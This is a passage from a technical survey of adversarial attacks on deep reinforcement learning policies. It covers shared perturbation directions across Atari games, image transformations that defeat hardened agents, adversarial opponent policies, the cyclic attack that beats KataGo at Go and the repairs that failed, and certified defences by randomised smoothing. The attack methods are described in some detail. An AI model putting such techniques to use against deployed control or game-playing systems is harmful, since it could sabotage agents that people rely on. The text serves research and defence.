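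Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features by perturbing each training picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelling it as that class. To a person, the new training set looked entirely mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. When they had picked the new classes at random, it got 63.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right, compared with 95.3 per cent after training on the original data and 10 per cent for guessing. Visible features may have contributed a little. But when every picture of one class received the same wrong label, so that relying on visible features would lead to wrong answers, the new classifier still got 43.7 per cent right. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary pictures.

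In another experiment, they made pictures that kept mainly what an adversarially trained network responds to. They started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the network's last internal layer reacted to it as it did to the original. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier with good robustness, but the same training on pictures made with an ordinary network produced one with almost none. So a classifier's vulnerability depends on its data as well as on its training method.

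This would also explain transfer, since two networks that learn from similar data will probably pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on mislabelled pictures made with the network ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures.

This does not make the weakness inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They describe a data distribution on which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while robust training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

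For a policy, frames replace the pictures and the best action replaces the label. If the hypothesis also holds for policies, replacing the network would not remove the weakness, because the new network would learn to rely on the same features. Adding noise to the weights would not remove it either, because the different draws of a NoisyNet would share weak directions, which an attacker could find by averaging over the draws. A penalty during training could work better, because it raises the loss when the network relies on fragile features.

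### One direction for a whole episode

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) looked for such features in Atari policies. Korkmaz calls a vector v a *high-sensitivity direction* if, for some step size ε, adding εv to every observation greatly lowers the expected return, while adding a random vector of the same length barely changes it. The comparison with a random vector excludes cases where any perturbation of that size would lower the return. Measuring the return instead of the chosen action excludes perturbations that change the action but do little harm to the return.

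Korkmaz shows how such directions arise in a linear policy, which gives each action a the score w_a · s and takes the action with the highest score. Suppose that much of the reward comes from a set of states in which the best action leads every other by more than c and less than d. Suppose also that some action b earns nothing in many of these states. Adding εw_b to the observation raises b's score relative to another action a by

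ε ( ‖w_b‖² − w_a · w_b ) ≥ ε (1 − α) ‖w_b‖²,

where α < 1 limits how much the weight vectors overlap. With ε = 2d / [(1 − α)‖w_b‖²], b gains at least 2d on every rival. That is more than any lead in these states, so the policy takes b in all of them.

The effects of a random step of the same length mostly cancel out, as in the linear model of FGSM. A DQN has 28,224 inputs. If the weight vectors have equal length and don't overlap, the step along w_b raises b's score by 2d, while a random step typically changes it by about 0.012d. The best action therefore keeps its lead unless c is very small.

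The vector w_b is the same in every state, which explains why one perturbation can work throughout an episode. But w_b is a property of the network, and under this argument it need not carry useful information about the game. The argument also gives no reason to expect policies trained on different games to have similar weight vectors.

### Results in six Atari games

Korkmaz trained policies with double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on six games. To compute a direction, the experiments used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the action:

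minimise c · J(s′) + ‖s′ − s‖₂²,

where J falls as the network turns away from its preferred action, and c here sets the weight on J. A second attack, the elastic-net attack, adds a multiple of ‖s′ − s‖₁, which favours changing fewer pixels. Korkmaz scaled each direction to a fixed ℓ2 length κ, short enough for Gaussian noise of that length to do little harm.

Korkmaz tested these directions in increasingly general settings. The baseline was an ordinary attack that recomputed the direction in every state. In the next setting, Korkmaz computed one direction from a random state and added it to every frame of a separate episode. In the third, the direction came from a policy playing a different game. The table gives the *impact*, averaged over ten episodes. Zero means the agent lost no score, and one means its score fell to what it would get by choosing the worst action in every state.

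| Perturbation | BankHeist | CrazyClimber | JamesBond | Pong | RoadRunner | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Elastic-net, every state | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Elastic-net, one state | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Elastic-net, another game | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Carlini–Wagner, every state | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
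| Carlini–Wagner, one state | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Carlini–Wagner, another game | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Elastic-net directions from a single state did far more harm than noise in all six games. Directions from another game had impacts between 0.31 and 0.99. When Korkmaz tested pairs of games, in half of the games some other game's direction had at least as much impact as the game's own.

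The Carlini–Wagner results are much less consistent. In BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, directions from another game did no more harm than Gaussian noise. The evidence that different games share weak directions therefore depends heavily on the method used to compute them.

The elastic-net attack may transfer better because it concentrates its change in fewer pixels. A few strongly altered pixels can look like an object, as the fake ball did in the ℓ1 attack on Pong by Huang and colleagues, and those ℓ1 attacks also transferred unusually well. Some of the elastic-net attack's impact may therefore come from bright or dark spots in general rather than from the particular direction. Gaussian noise is a poor control for this because it spreads its change thinly over the whole frame. A better control would change the same number of pixels by the same amounts at random locations.

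An attacker who can choose a new perturbation in every state can also reuse the same one, so the best per-state attack must do at least as much harm as the best fixed direction. Yet the per-state elastic-net attack used as the baseline did clearly less harm than one fixed direction in four of the six games in the table. In JamesBond its impact was 0.10, compared with 0.91 for a direction from another game. The per-state attacks were evidently far from the worst case, so their results understate how vulnerable these policies are.

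Korkmaz attributes the gap to the actions the perturbations cause. In JamesBond, the per-state attack pushed the agent towards a different action each time. The fixed direction kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, the agent got stuck in a position where almost any other action would have freed it.

When the fixed direction changed a decision in CrazyClimber, the policy switched to the same action 71 per cent of the time. In RoadRunner, 28 per cent of changed decisions switched to either of the two actions that move the player directly left, compared with about 11 per cent if the changes had been spread evenly over the game's 18 actions. Korkmaz takes such shifts as evidence that the direction corresponds to a non-robust feature that the policy uses to choose the action it switches to.

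However, the linear policy would show the same shift even if w_b were unrelated to the game. Ilyas and colleagues had stronger evidence, because a new classifier could learn real classes from the perturbations alone. Korkmaz did not run the equivalent test for policies, which would be to perturb recorded frames until an ordinary policy preferred a randomly chosen action, label each frame with that action, and train a new network on the result. If that network could then play the unperturbed game, the perturbations would contain information useful for playing it.

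### From ordinary policies to hardened ones

Korkmaz next applied directions from ordinary policies to policies trained with SA-DDQN, which penalises a policy when perturbations change its preferred action. This is a demanding test of whether directions are shared, because the training discourages this kind of sensitivity. The figures are again impacts.

| Game played by the hardened policy | Gaussian noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
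|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| BankHeist | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The perturbations used against the Pong and RoadRunner policies were computed on CrazyClimber, a game about climbing a building. If a Pong policy scores 21 without an attack and −21 at worst, an impact of 0.66 lowers its score to about −7.

SA-DDQN therefore had not eliminated the weakness in these three policies for perturbations of this length, though it might have for the perturbations it was trained against. SA-DDQN limits the change to each pixel, while Korkmaz limited the total ℓ2 length, much of which a sparse perturbation can put into a few pixels. Some of the harmful perturbations may lie outside the set covered in training.

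In three games, some directions that harm ordinary policies also harm hardened ones. Korkmaz concludes that the two kinds of policy share the "exact same" high-sensitivity directions, and that these are part of the learning environment. That conclusion is stronger than the results support, because a hardened policy could still be most sensitive in quite different directions.

A further experiment compared four versions of double DQN, all playing Pong. A direction from one version had an impact of 1.0 on every version, and directions from another game had impacts of at least 0.97. This is weak evidence that architecture doesn't matter, because almost every attack in the main experiment also ruined the Pong policies, so differences between architectures would be hard to detect in this game. The four versions also covered only two network designs, and otherwise differed in how training sampled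 past experience.

### A map of the sensitive directions

Two years later, a different method led to a different picture of hardened policies. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computed the gradient g_i of the loss with respect to the observation in each state s_i that a policy visited. The *principal non-Lipschitz direction* G is the unit vector along which these gradients are largest overall:

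G_S = the unit vector z that maximises (1/n) Σ_i (z · g_i)².

This is the leading eigenvector of L(S) = (1/n) Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ, the same calculation as in principal component analysis. To compare two sets of states, S and S′, the paper uses the ratio

Λ(S′, S) = [ G_{S′}ᵀ L(S) G_{S′} ] / [ G_Sᵀ L(S) G_S ].

It lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means the principal direction from S′ captures as much of the sensitivity in S as S's own principal direction does.

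For two separate, unperturbed sets of states from the same policy, the ratio was 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in BankHeist, 0.77 in RoadRunner and 0.49 in Pong. The main direction was therefore fairly stable in the first three games but much less so in Pong. Yet in the 2022 experiments almost any computed direction ruined the Pong policy's score, so a perturbation evidently doesn't have to follow the policy's most sensitive direction to do great harm.

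Perturbing the observations also changed the main direction. When one set of states came from episodes under a Carlini–Wagner attack, the ratio fell to 0.28 in BankHeist, 0.16 in RoadRunner and 0.04 in Pong, but only to 0.95 in Freeway. So part of the map depends on which states the policy visits and how the attacker alters them.

For SA-DDQN policies, the sensitive areas were more concentrated and lay in different parts of the screen. Korkmaz calls them "disjoint" from those of ordinary policies, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 statement that the directions are exactly the same. Weaker versions of both findings can hold, because the earlier experiments tested whether an old direction still does harm, while the map shows where sensitivity is greatest. Hardening may have created new main weaknesses while only partly removing the old ones. However, the comparison of the two kinds of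 policy relies on images of the directions and does not measure how much they overlap.

The hardened policies' sensitivity also varied more from state to state in RoadRunner and Freeway. The paper plots standardised gradients, so this doesn't show that their sensitivity was greater on average.

The 2024 results are evidence against the strongest version of the environmental explanation, because if training can move the main weak directions, they aren't a fixed property of the game. The results are still consistent with the hypothesis of Ilyas and colleagues, which allows robust training to select different features from the same data.

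### The environment, the network or the display

Transfer between games goes beyond the non-robust-features hypothesis, which predicts that networks trained on similar data will share fragile features. A pattern that helps an agent climb a building has no obvious use in Pong. If the same direction harms both policies, the cause is more likely something the two games or the two networks have in common.

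Policies trained on different Atari games may share weak directions because the games look similar or because the networks are similar. The games come from one console, many show small objects against plain backgrounds, and researchers usually reduce their frames to the same small stack of grey images. The policies use similar convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole screen, and two such networks may learn similar filters even from different games. Korkmaz's experiments varied the game but not the display format or the basic type of network, so they cannot separate these explanations.

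One can compute a weak direction from data without using any network. Tramèr and colleagues shifted inputs along the difference between the averages of two classes. They proved that, under certain conditions on the data, this perturbation transfers from linear classifiers to more complex models. For a policy, one could subtract the average frame in which a strong player moves left from the average frame in which it moves right. If shifting frames along this difference harmed many separately trained policies, the case that the environment causes the weakness would be stronger, because no network's gradients were used to compute the direction.

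A brief search of work up to 2026 found no independent replication of Korkmaz's experiments in deep reinforcement learning, but one may exist. The closest evidence comes from robots that learn from demonstrations. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* tested a behaviour-cloning policy for lifting a cube. A fixed perturbation computed on that policy cut its success rate from 97 to 7 per cent. Perturbations computed on other policies trained with the same algorithm left the success rate at 77 per cent on average, compared with 100 per cent under random noise. Most of the damage in this task therefore depended on the weights of the policy used to compute the perturbation.

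In a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a rod, transfer was strong in one direction and weak in the other. Perturbations computed on a diffusion policy, which builds its actions from random noise, cut the behaviour-cloning policy's success rate to 4 per cent. Perturbations computed on the behaviour-cloning policy left the diffusion policy's success rate at 93 per cent. Both policies had learned the same task with the same type of image encoder, so neither the task nor the encoder can fully explain which perturbations transfer. The study did not establish whether transfer comes from shared visual features, architecture, training loss or behaviour.

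Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, also found limits to how far weak directions are shared, in tests on a physical surgical robot. A fixed perturbation computed on one policy, ACT, transferred poorly to π₀, a policy of a different design, on the same suturing task. A fixed perturbation computed for removing simulated dead tissue also transferred poorly to suturing, even though both tasks used the same robot and image size. A more adaptable attack, in which a small network alters each frame to imitate a change in lighting, transferred from ACT to π₀, but only to a limited extent between tasks. The results are rough, with ten trials per condition, but they suggest that a common image format is not enough to make weak directions carry over from one task to another.

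Another explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in its internal activations. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit this overlap. If 50 other features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 changes the target by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, although each contributes only 0.01.

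Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. Greater superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They had only indirect evidence for larger image classifiers, because nobody can yet control superposition in them. They did not test policies. They also suggest that superposition could explain the mislabelled-picture experiment, since perturbations that exploit overlapping features could still contain useful combinations of them. That experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the weakness comes from the data or from how the network stores what it learns. The two may be hard to separate even in principle, because Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition in the small networks by changing how often each feature appeared in the data.

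## Whether protection against one kind of attack holds against another

A defence that stops one attack may fail against another, and what the failure means depends on how the two attacks differ. The second attacker may search the same set of perturbations more effectively, or may change the image in a way that the set does not include, such as rotating it. The attacker may also act in the environment without altering the observations directly, as an opponent in a game does.

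If a better search finds attacks that succeed within the set of perturbations a defence was designed to cover, the defence has not eliminated the weakness, however well it did in earlier tests. But it may have done everything its designers claimed and still fail on rotated images, because a small limit on the change to each pixel doesn't cover rotation.

### A better search within the same budget

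SA-PPO's two-legged walker withstood a gradient attack but not a learned one, so protection can fail even against attacks within its budget. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) compared FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack on Atari agents in two experiments, only one of which tested a defence.

Their attacker is a DQN that decides at each step whether to perturb the frame, while one of the three methods computes the perturbation. The attacker's reward is

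½ · [ N_changed / N_attacked − N_attacked / N_steps ] + ½ · (R_max − R) / (R_max − R_min),

where N_attacked counts the frames perturbed so far, N_changed counts the perturbations that changed the agent's action, and R is the agent's score so far. The attacker does best by ruining the game with a few well-timed perturbations.

In Seaquest, one attacker was trained with each method to time its attacks, then tested with the other methods too. The PGD-trained attacker scored 0.81 with either PGD or FGSM, and 0.72 with Carlini–Wagner. The FGSM-trained attacker scored 0.80 with FGSM, 0.76 with PGD and 0.64 with Carlini–Wagner. Timing transferred much better between methods than between games, since a PGD-trained attacker from Seaquest scored only 0.04 in Pong. But the target was always an undefended DQN, so these results cannot show whether a defence against PGD also stops Carlini–Wagner.

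In the other experiment, which is relevant to this question, Li, Pan and Cambria froze the PGD attacker, fine-tuned the DQN on the attacker's frames, and attacked the hardened DQN with all three methods. These are the hardened agent's scores.

| Game | No attack | PGD | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.87 | 19.94 | 18.59 | 19.24 |
| Fishing Derby | 31.34 | 30.06 | 27.22 | 10.31 |
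| Boxing | 74.66 | 58.56 | 40.65 | 36.34 |
| Seaquest | 1,400 | 1,080 | 980 | 950 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,020 | 660 | 587 | 464 |

Training an agent against PGD attacks also gave it some protection against other attacks. In Pong, attacks reduced the ordinary agent's score to between −8.69 and −11.44, while the hardened agent lost hardly more than a point under any method. However, the hardened agent did best against PGD in every game. In Fishing Derby, PGD reduced its score by 4 per cent, and Carlini–Wagner reduced it by 67 per cent.

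FGSM, a single-step attack, is usually weaker than PGD, but it did more harm to the hardened agent in all five games. If the two attacks are equally strong and the games are independent, this would happen by chance about once in 32 times. Athalye and colleagues list one-step attacks outperforming multi-step ones as a symptom of gradient masking. If both attacks had the same perturbation budget, the agent had probably learned to cope with the patterns PGD tends to produce, while other perturbations within that budget still worked.

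The Carlini–Wagner scores are harder to interpret because that attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change each pixel, so its perturbations may lie outside the set on which the agent trained. All the scores probably overstate how well the defence works, because no attacker learned when to attack by training against the hardened agent.

A defence that never trains on attacked episodes has less opportunity to overfit to one attack. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) proposed such a defence in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, which detects suspicious observations and cleans them. They tested it on simulated control tasks under four kinds of observation attack and reported results comparable to adversarial training. Like the filters in *ARB4WM*, though, it may protect much less against an attacker who takes it into account.

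In image classification, adversarial training countered single-step attacks, and researchers responded with multi-step ones. According to *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), defences against adversarial examples typically counter specific attacks and give little protection against others.

### Changes of image that the budget does not cover

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered Atari frames in six ways that require no knowledge of the policy:

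- Brightness and contrast: every pixel value s becomes αs + β.
- Compression: the frame loses fine detail and gains the blocky artefacts of a heavily compressed photograph.
- Perspective: the frame's corners move slightly, as if the camera had tilted.
- Blur: each pixel takes the median value of the k × k square around it.
- Rotation: the frame turns by a few degrees at most.
- Shift: the whole frame moves by one or two pixels.

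Each change follows a fixed rule, so the attacker doesn't need the agent's weights, queries to the agent or a substitute model. A badly mounted camera could produce some of these changes without any attacker.

On ordinary policies in five games, the six changes did roughly as much harm as a Carlini–Wagner attack with full access to the network, and in JamesBond they did more. Some were very slight, such as a 1.4-degree rotation that reduced the agent's average score in BankHeist to 2 points. Korkmaz measured how different the frames look using a metric that is based on an image network's internal activations and tends to agree with human judgement. By this metric, the perspective change in Pong was about a fortieth as large as the Carlini–Wagner perturbation, but the blurred frames in BankHeist differed from the originals more than the Carlini–Wagner frames did.

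The next experiment applied the same changes to policies trained with SA-DDQN and RADIAL to resist attacks. The figures are again impacts, but an impact of 1 now means the game's minimum score.

| Change | BankHeist: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compression | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
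| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every change except blur ruined the performance of all three kinds of policy in both games. Neither defence guaranteed protection against such changes. Both were limited to changes of one or a few grey levels per pixel, and shifting a frame by one pixel can far exceed that by turning a black pixel at the edge of an object white.

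Blur in BankHeist is an exception, since it ruined the ordinary policy but barely affected the SA-DDQN one. Training against small changes to individual pixels may make a policy rely less on the fine detail that blurring removes. But RADIAL also trains against such changes, and its BankHeist policy did no better under blur than the ordinary one, so robust training doesn't always have this effect.

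Korkmaz concludes that hardened policies are less robust than ordinary ones. The evidence for this is an experiment that varied the size of the change. Raising the brightness by a β of between 3.1 and 20 made the hardened policy collapse, with an impact close to 1, but had a negligible effect on the ordinary one. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, this makes every pixel lighter by 1 to 8 per cent of the full range. The table is not evidence for the conclusion, because its settings came from the experiments on ordinary policies and had already reduced those policies' scores almost to the minimum, so a hardened policy could hardly do worse.

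Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail, whereas brightness changes the whole frame, and a policy trained to resist the first may become more sensitive to the second. A linear example shows how this could happen. Suppose that one action's score exceeds another's by a weighted sum of the pixels. An attacker who can change every pixel by one grey level can reduce this gap by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Brightening every pixel by one level changes the gap only by the sum of the weights, in which positive and negative weights cancel.

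Suppose these two sums are 100 and 1 for an ordinary policy. A one-level attack can change the lead by 100 points, which easily reverses the decision, but a uniform brightness shift of 20 levels changes it by only 20 points. Now suppose the sums are 20 and 15 for a hardened policy. A one-level attack can change the lead by at most 20 points, which is too little to reverse the decision, but a brightness shift of two levels changes it by 30 points, which is enough. The hardened policy's guarantee still holds because it covers only changes of up to one level, but the policy is more fragile than the ordinary one to ordinary changes in lighting.

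So the claim holds well for moderate changes in brightness. Korkmaz reports a similar pattern for contrast, rotation and compression, but this experiment left out blur, the one change that a hardened policy clearly resisted better. The evidence is also thin for a general conclusion about robust training, since it covers two hardening methods and the table covers only two games. It does show that protection against pixel changes within a small limit can come with less protection against changes outside that limit.

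### Opponents that leave the observations alone

When several agents share an environment, an attacker can control one of them and influence what the others see by moving. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced the term *adversarial policy* for such an attacker in *Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Like an adversary that learns to perturb observations, the attacker trains by reinforcement learning against a fixed victim, but its actions are legal moves in the game. Only the game's rules and the simulator's physics limit what the victim may see, with no perturbation bound ε.

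Gleave and colleagues studied contests between simulated robots. In one, the victim wins by running past its opponent to a finish line. A normal opponent wins 47 per cent of the time by getting in the way. The adversarial opponent wins 86 per cent of the time without ever standing up. The researchers trained the adversaries for less than 3 per cent as many time steps as the victims. The adversaries win by taking up positions that push the activations of the victim's network far from their usual range, not by playing well in general. Humanoid victims, which have many joints and therefore many observation values, were much more vulnerable than simpler four-legged ones.

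The counterpart of the worst-case return in these games is the victim's *exploitability*:

exploitability(π) = V* − min_μ J(π, μ).

Here J(π, μ) is the victim's expected return against an opponent with policy μ, and V* is the return that optimal play guarantees against any opponent. Each trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

The study does not test victims hardened against perturbed observations. There is little reason to expect such hardening to help, because an opponent lying on the ground changes the victim's observations by much more than a small ε.

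### The cyclic attack on KataGo

The robots in those contests were not especially skilful, so their weakness might have come from poor training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a tree search, and reaches superhuman strength at about 64 *visits*, or search steps, per move.

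The attacker can query KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its weights or compute its gradients. It trains by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns. When the attacker searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo misjudges the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that this *cyclic attack* won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, and Wang and colleagues could still beat KataGo at 10 million visits.

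The adversary is otherwise a poor player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games* on the same site. The adversary also transferred poorly, even to other versions of KataGo, but the idea behind its attack transferred much better. Another of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it to win convincingly against a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help. A transfer test that only replays a trained attack can therefore badly understate how widely programs share a weakness.

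### Three repairs and the attacks that beat them

Go should be a favourable setting for a defence because the programs play far better than people, the attacker can choose only among legal moves, and the cyclic attack is simple enough to explain to a beginner. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They wanted a program that would avoid game-losing blunders that a human would not make, would force an attacker to use a lot of compute to train an adversary, and would overcome its remaining weaknesses by searching more. These aims are less strict than zero exploitability.

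KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun the most direct repair, which was to train KataGo on positions with cyclic groups. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of its training games started from such positions, and this share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. Playing without search, the May 2023 version won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original adversary. But after the researchers trained the adversary further against this version, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

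More training of the same kind did not protect KataGo from new adversaries. Against the version of December 2023, a newly trained cyclic adversary won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary, trained from an early, non-cyclic starting point, learned the *gift attack*. In this attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then stops it from taking back a stone. The gift attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more. Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that builds larger, oblong rings. It won 56 per cent of games against the version of May 2024 at 65,536 visits.

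The researchers then automated the repair process. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained a new adversary against the updated KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. While KataGo was training, 18 per cent of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on, and with enough search it generally beat all earlier adversaries too. Each version was still vulnerable to the next adversary, and the last adversary won 42 per cent of games against the final version at 65,536 visits.

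The researchers also trained a new adversary that was not part of the nine rounds. It found another kind of ring and won 81 per cent of games against the final version at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, even after 1,401 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor. The nine rounds had therefore made KataGo considerably harder to beat, at least for a new attacker.

The remaining repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, in which every point on the board can influence every other directly. The program learned only from its own games and reached the level of top human players. The original adversary beat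 it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

| Defence | New attack | Attack's win rate | Victim's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training (December 2023) | Retrained cyclic attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| Cyclic positions in training (December 2023) | Gift attack | 91% | 512 |
| Positions from both new attacks added (May 2024) | Larger rings | 56% | 65,536 |
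| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 78% | 65,536 |

The separately trained adversary used less than 5 per cent of the computing that went into its victim, and the last adversary of the series used 26 per cent. But most of the victim's computing went into learning Go rather than defending against attacks. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so defenders also needed far more computing to find new weaknesses than to repair known ones.

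### Why the repairs did not generalise

In a comment on *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' summary of this work, Wu points out that cyclic groups come in an enormous number of varieties. The ring may be large or small, and the stones inside it may be safe, doomed or undecided. The ring and another group may also be in a race to capture each other. Self-play explores ordinary fights of this kind thoroughly but rarely produces rings, so the network has too little data to learn them well. An adversary finds and exploits one or two of the resulting flaws and does not need to find the others.

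He explains the gift attack differently. The rule about repeated positions almost never affects the correct move, and the same arrangement of stones is usually harmless. When he changed the rule in the network's input, its predictions for these positions did not change. The network has apparently learned to ignore the rule, which is nearly always correct but leads to a disastrous mistake in this attack.

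After the vision transformer failed, Tseng and colleagues suggested self-play as the likely cause of the cyclic weakness. A test in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes it less likely that self-play is the only cause. Ju and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, one purely convolutional and one with some transformer layers. Both then played the cyclic adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring, with 30 games for each. The convolutional network lost 70 per cent of these games, although it had never trained by self-play. Wu's explanation fits this result if rings are also rare in human games, as they probably are.

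The mixed network lost only 24 per cent. This is an improvement on known positions, but Ju and colleagues used the original adversary without training it further against the new network. The repairs to KataGo had also looked successful before anyone trained adversaries against them.

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no newly trained adversary against a later version of KataGo, so it is not known whether continued training has removed the vulnerability. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes calm territorial play in the deciding game and does not mention a cyclic attack, so the match is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength rather than its exploitability.

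### What a run of failed repairs can prove

Each successful attack proves that one particular program was exploitable. Together, the attacks show that a network can train on thousands of example games of an attack without learning the general idea that a beginner picks up from an explanation, but they do not show that every future repair must fail.

If a program has N separate weaknesses, each repair removes one, and attackers can always find another while any remain, then a successful attack after nine repairs shows only that N was at least ten. The tenth repair might remove the last weakness, or millions might remain. Wu's account of the many kinds of ring suggests that N is very large, but a single improvement in how the network evaluates rings could remove most of the weaknesses at once.

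The effort needed to find each new attack is more informative than the number of successful attacks, because it should rise as weaknesses become scarce. The evidence from Go is mixed. Against the final version of KataGo at 256 visits, the separately trained adversary passed a 60 per cent win rate sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended program. At 4,096 visits it had little success, whereas the original adversary had won 97 per cent of its games.

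The failures are also not independent tests, because all the adversaries came from the same training method, most started from an earlier cyclic adversary, and all the victims learned mainly by self-play. A weakness in self-play would make the repairs fail together without limiting what other methods could achieve.

In Go, an unexploitable player provably exists. Both players see the whole board, and the rule against repeated positions makes every game finite, so in principle one could work backwards from the final positions to find perfect play for each side. A player that followed it would have zero exploitability. Nobody can carry out this calculation for a full-sized board, and the proof does not show whether a network of practical size could learn such play. But it does mean that the failures so far come from the programs and their training, not from the game. Tseng and colleagues list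 several approaches they did not try, including training against a varied population of opponents and updating the victim while an adversary is still learning to exploit it.

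## Proven bounds on what a perturbation can do

Each repaired version of KataGo withstood the adversary it had trained against and then lost to a new one. A certificate avoids this cycle because it holds for every perturbation in a stated set, including those nobody has tried. Several methods obtain certificates by adding random noise to the policy's observations.

### From noisy copies to a proof

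The basic technique, *randomised smoothing*, comes from image classification. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn an ordinary classifier into a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and returns the class that the ordinary classifier predicts most often. A smoothed policy works the same way but returns the most frequent action.

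Suppose there are two actions, and the policy picks the leading one with probability p under the noise. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed policy's choice. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function Φ.

The proof works because a perturbation δ only moves the centre of the noise. The attacked copies follow the same Gaussian distribution as the clean ones, shifted by δ, and the two distributions overlap heavily if δ is short compared with σ. Cohen and colleagues consider every network that picks the leading action with probability p before the shift, and find the one for which that probability falls most. This worst-case network switches actions at a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. After the shift, it still picks the leading action with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long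 as δ is shorter than R. Every other network with the same p is at least as likely to pick that action, so the result holds for any architecture. The interval bounds used in RADIAL's training, by contrast, have to follow the perturbation through every layer.

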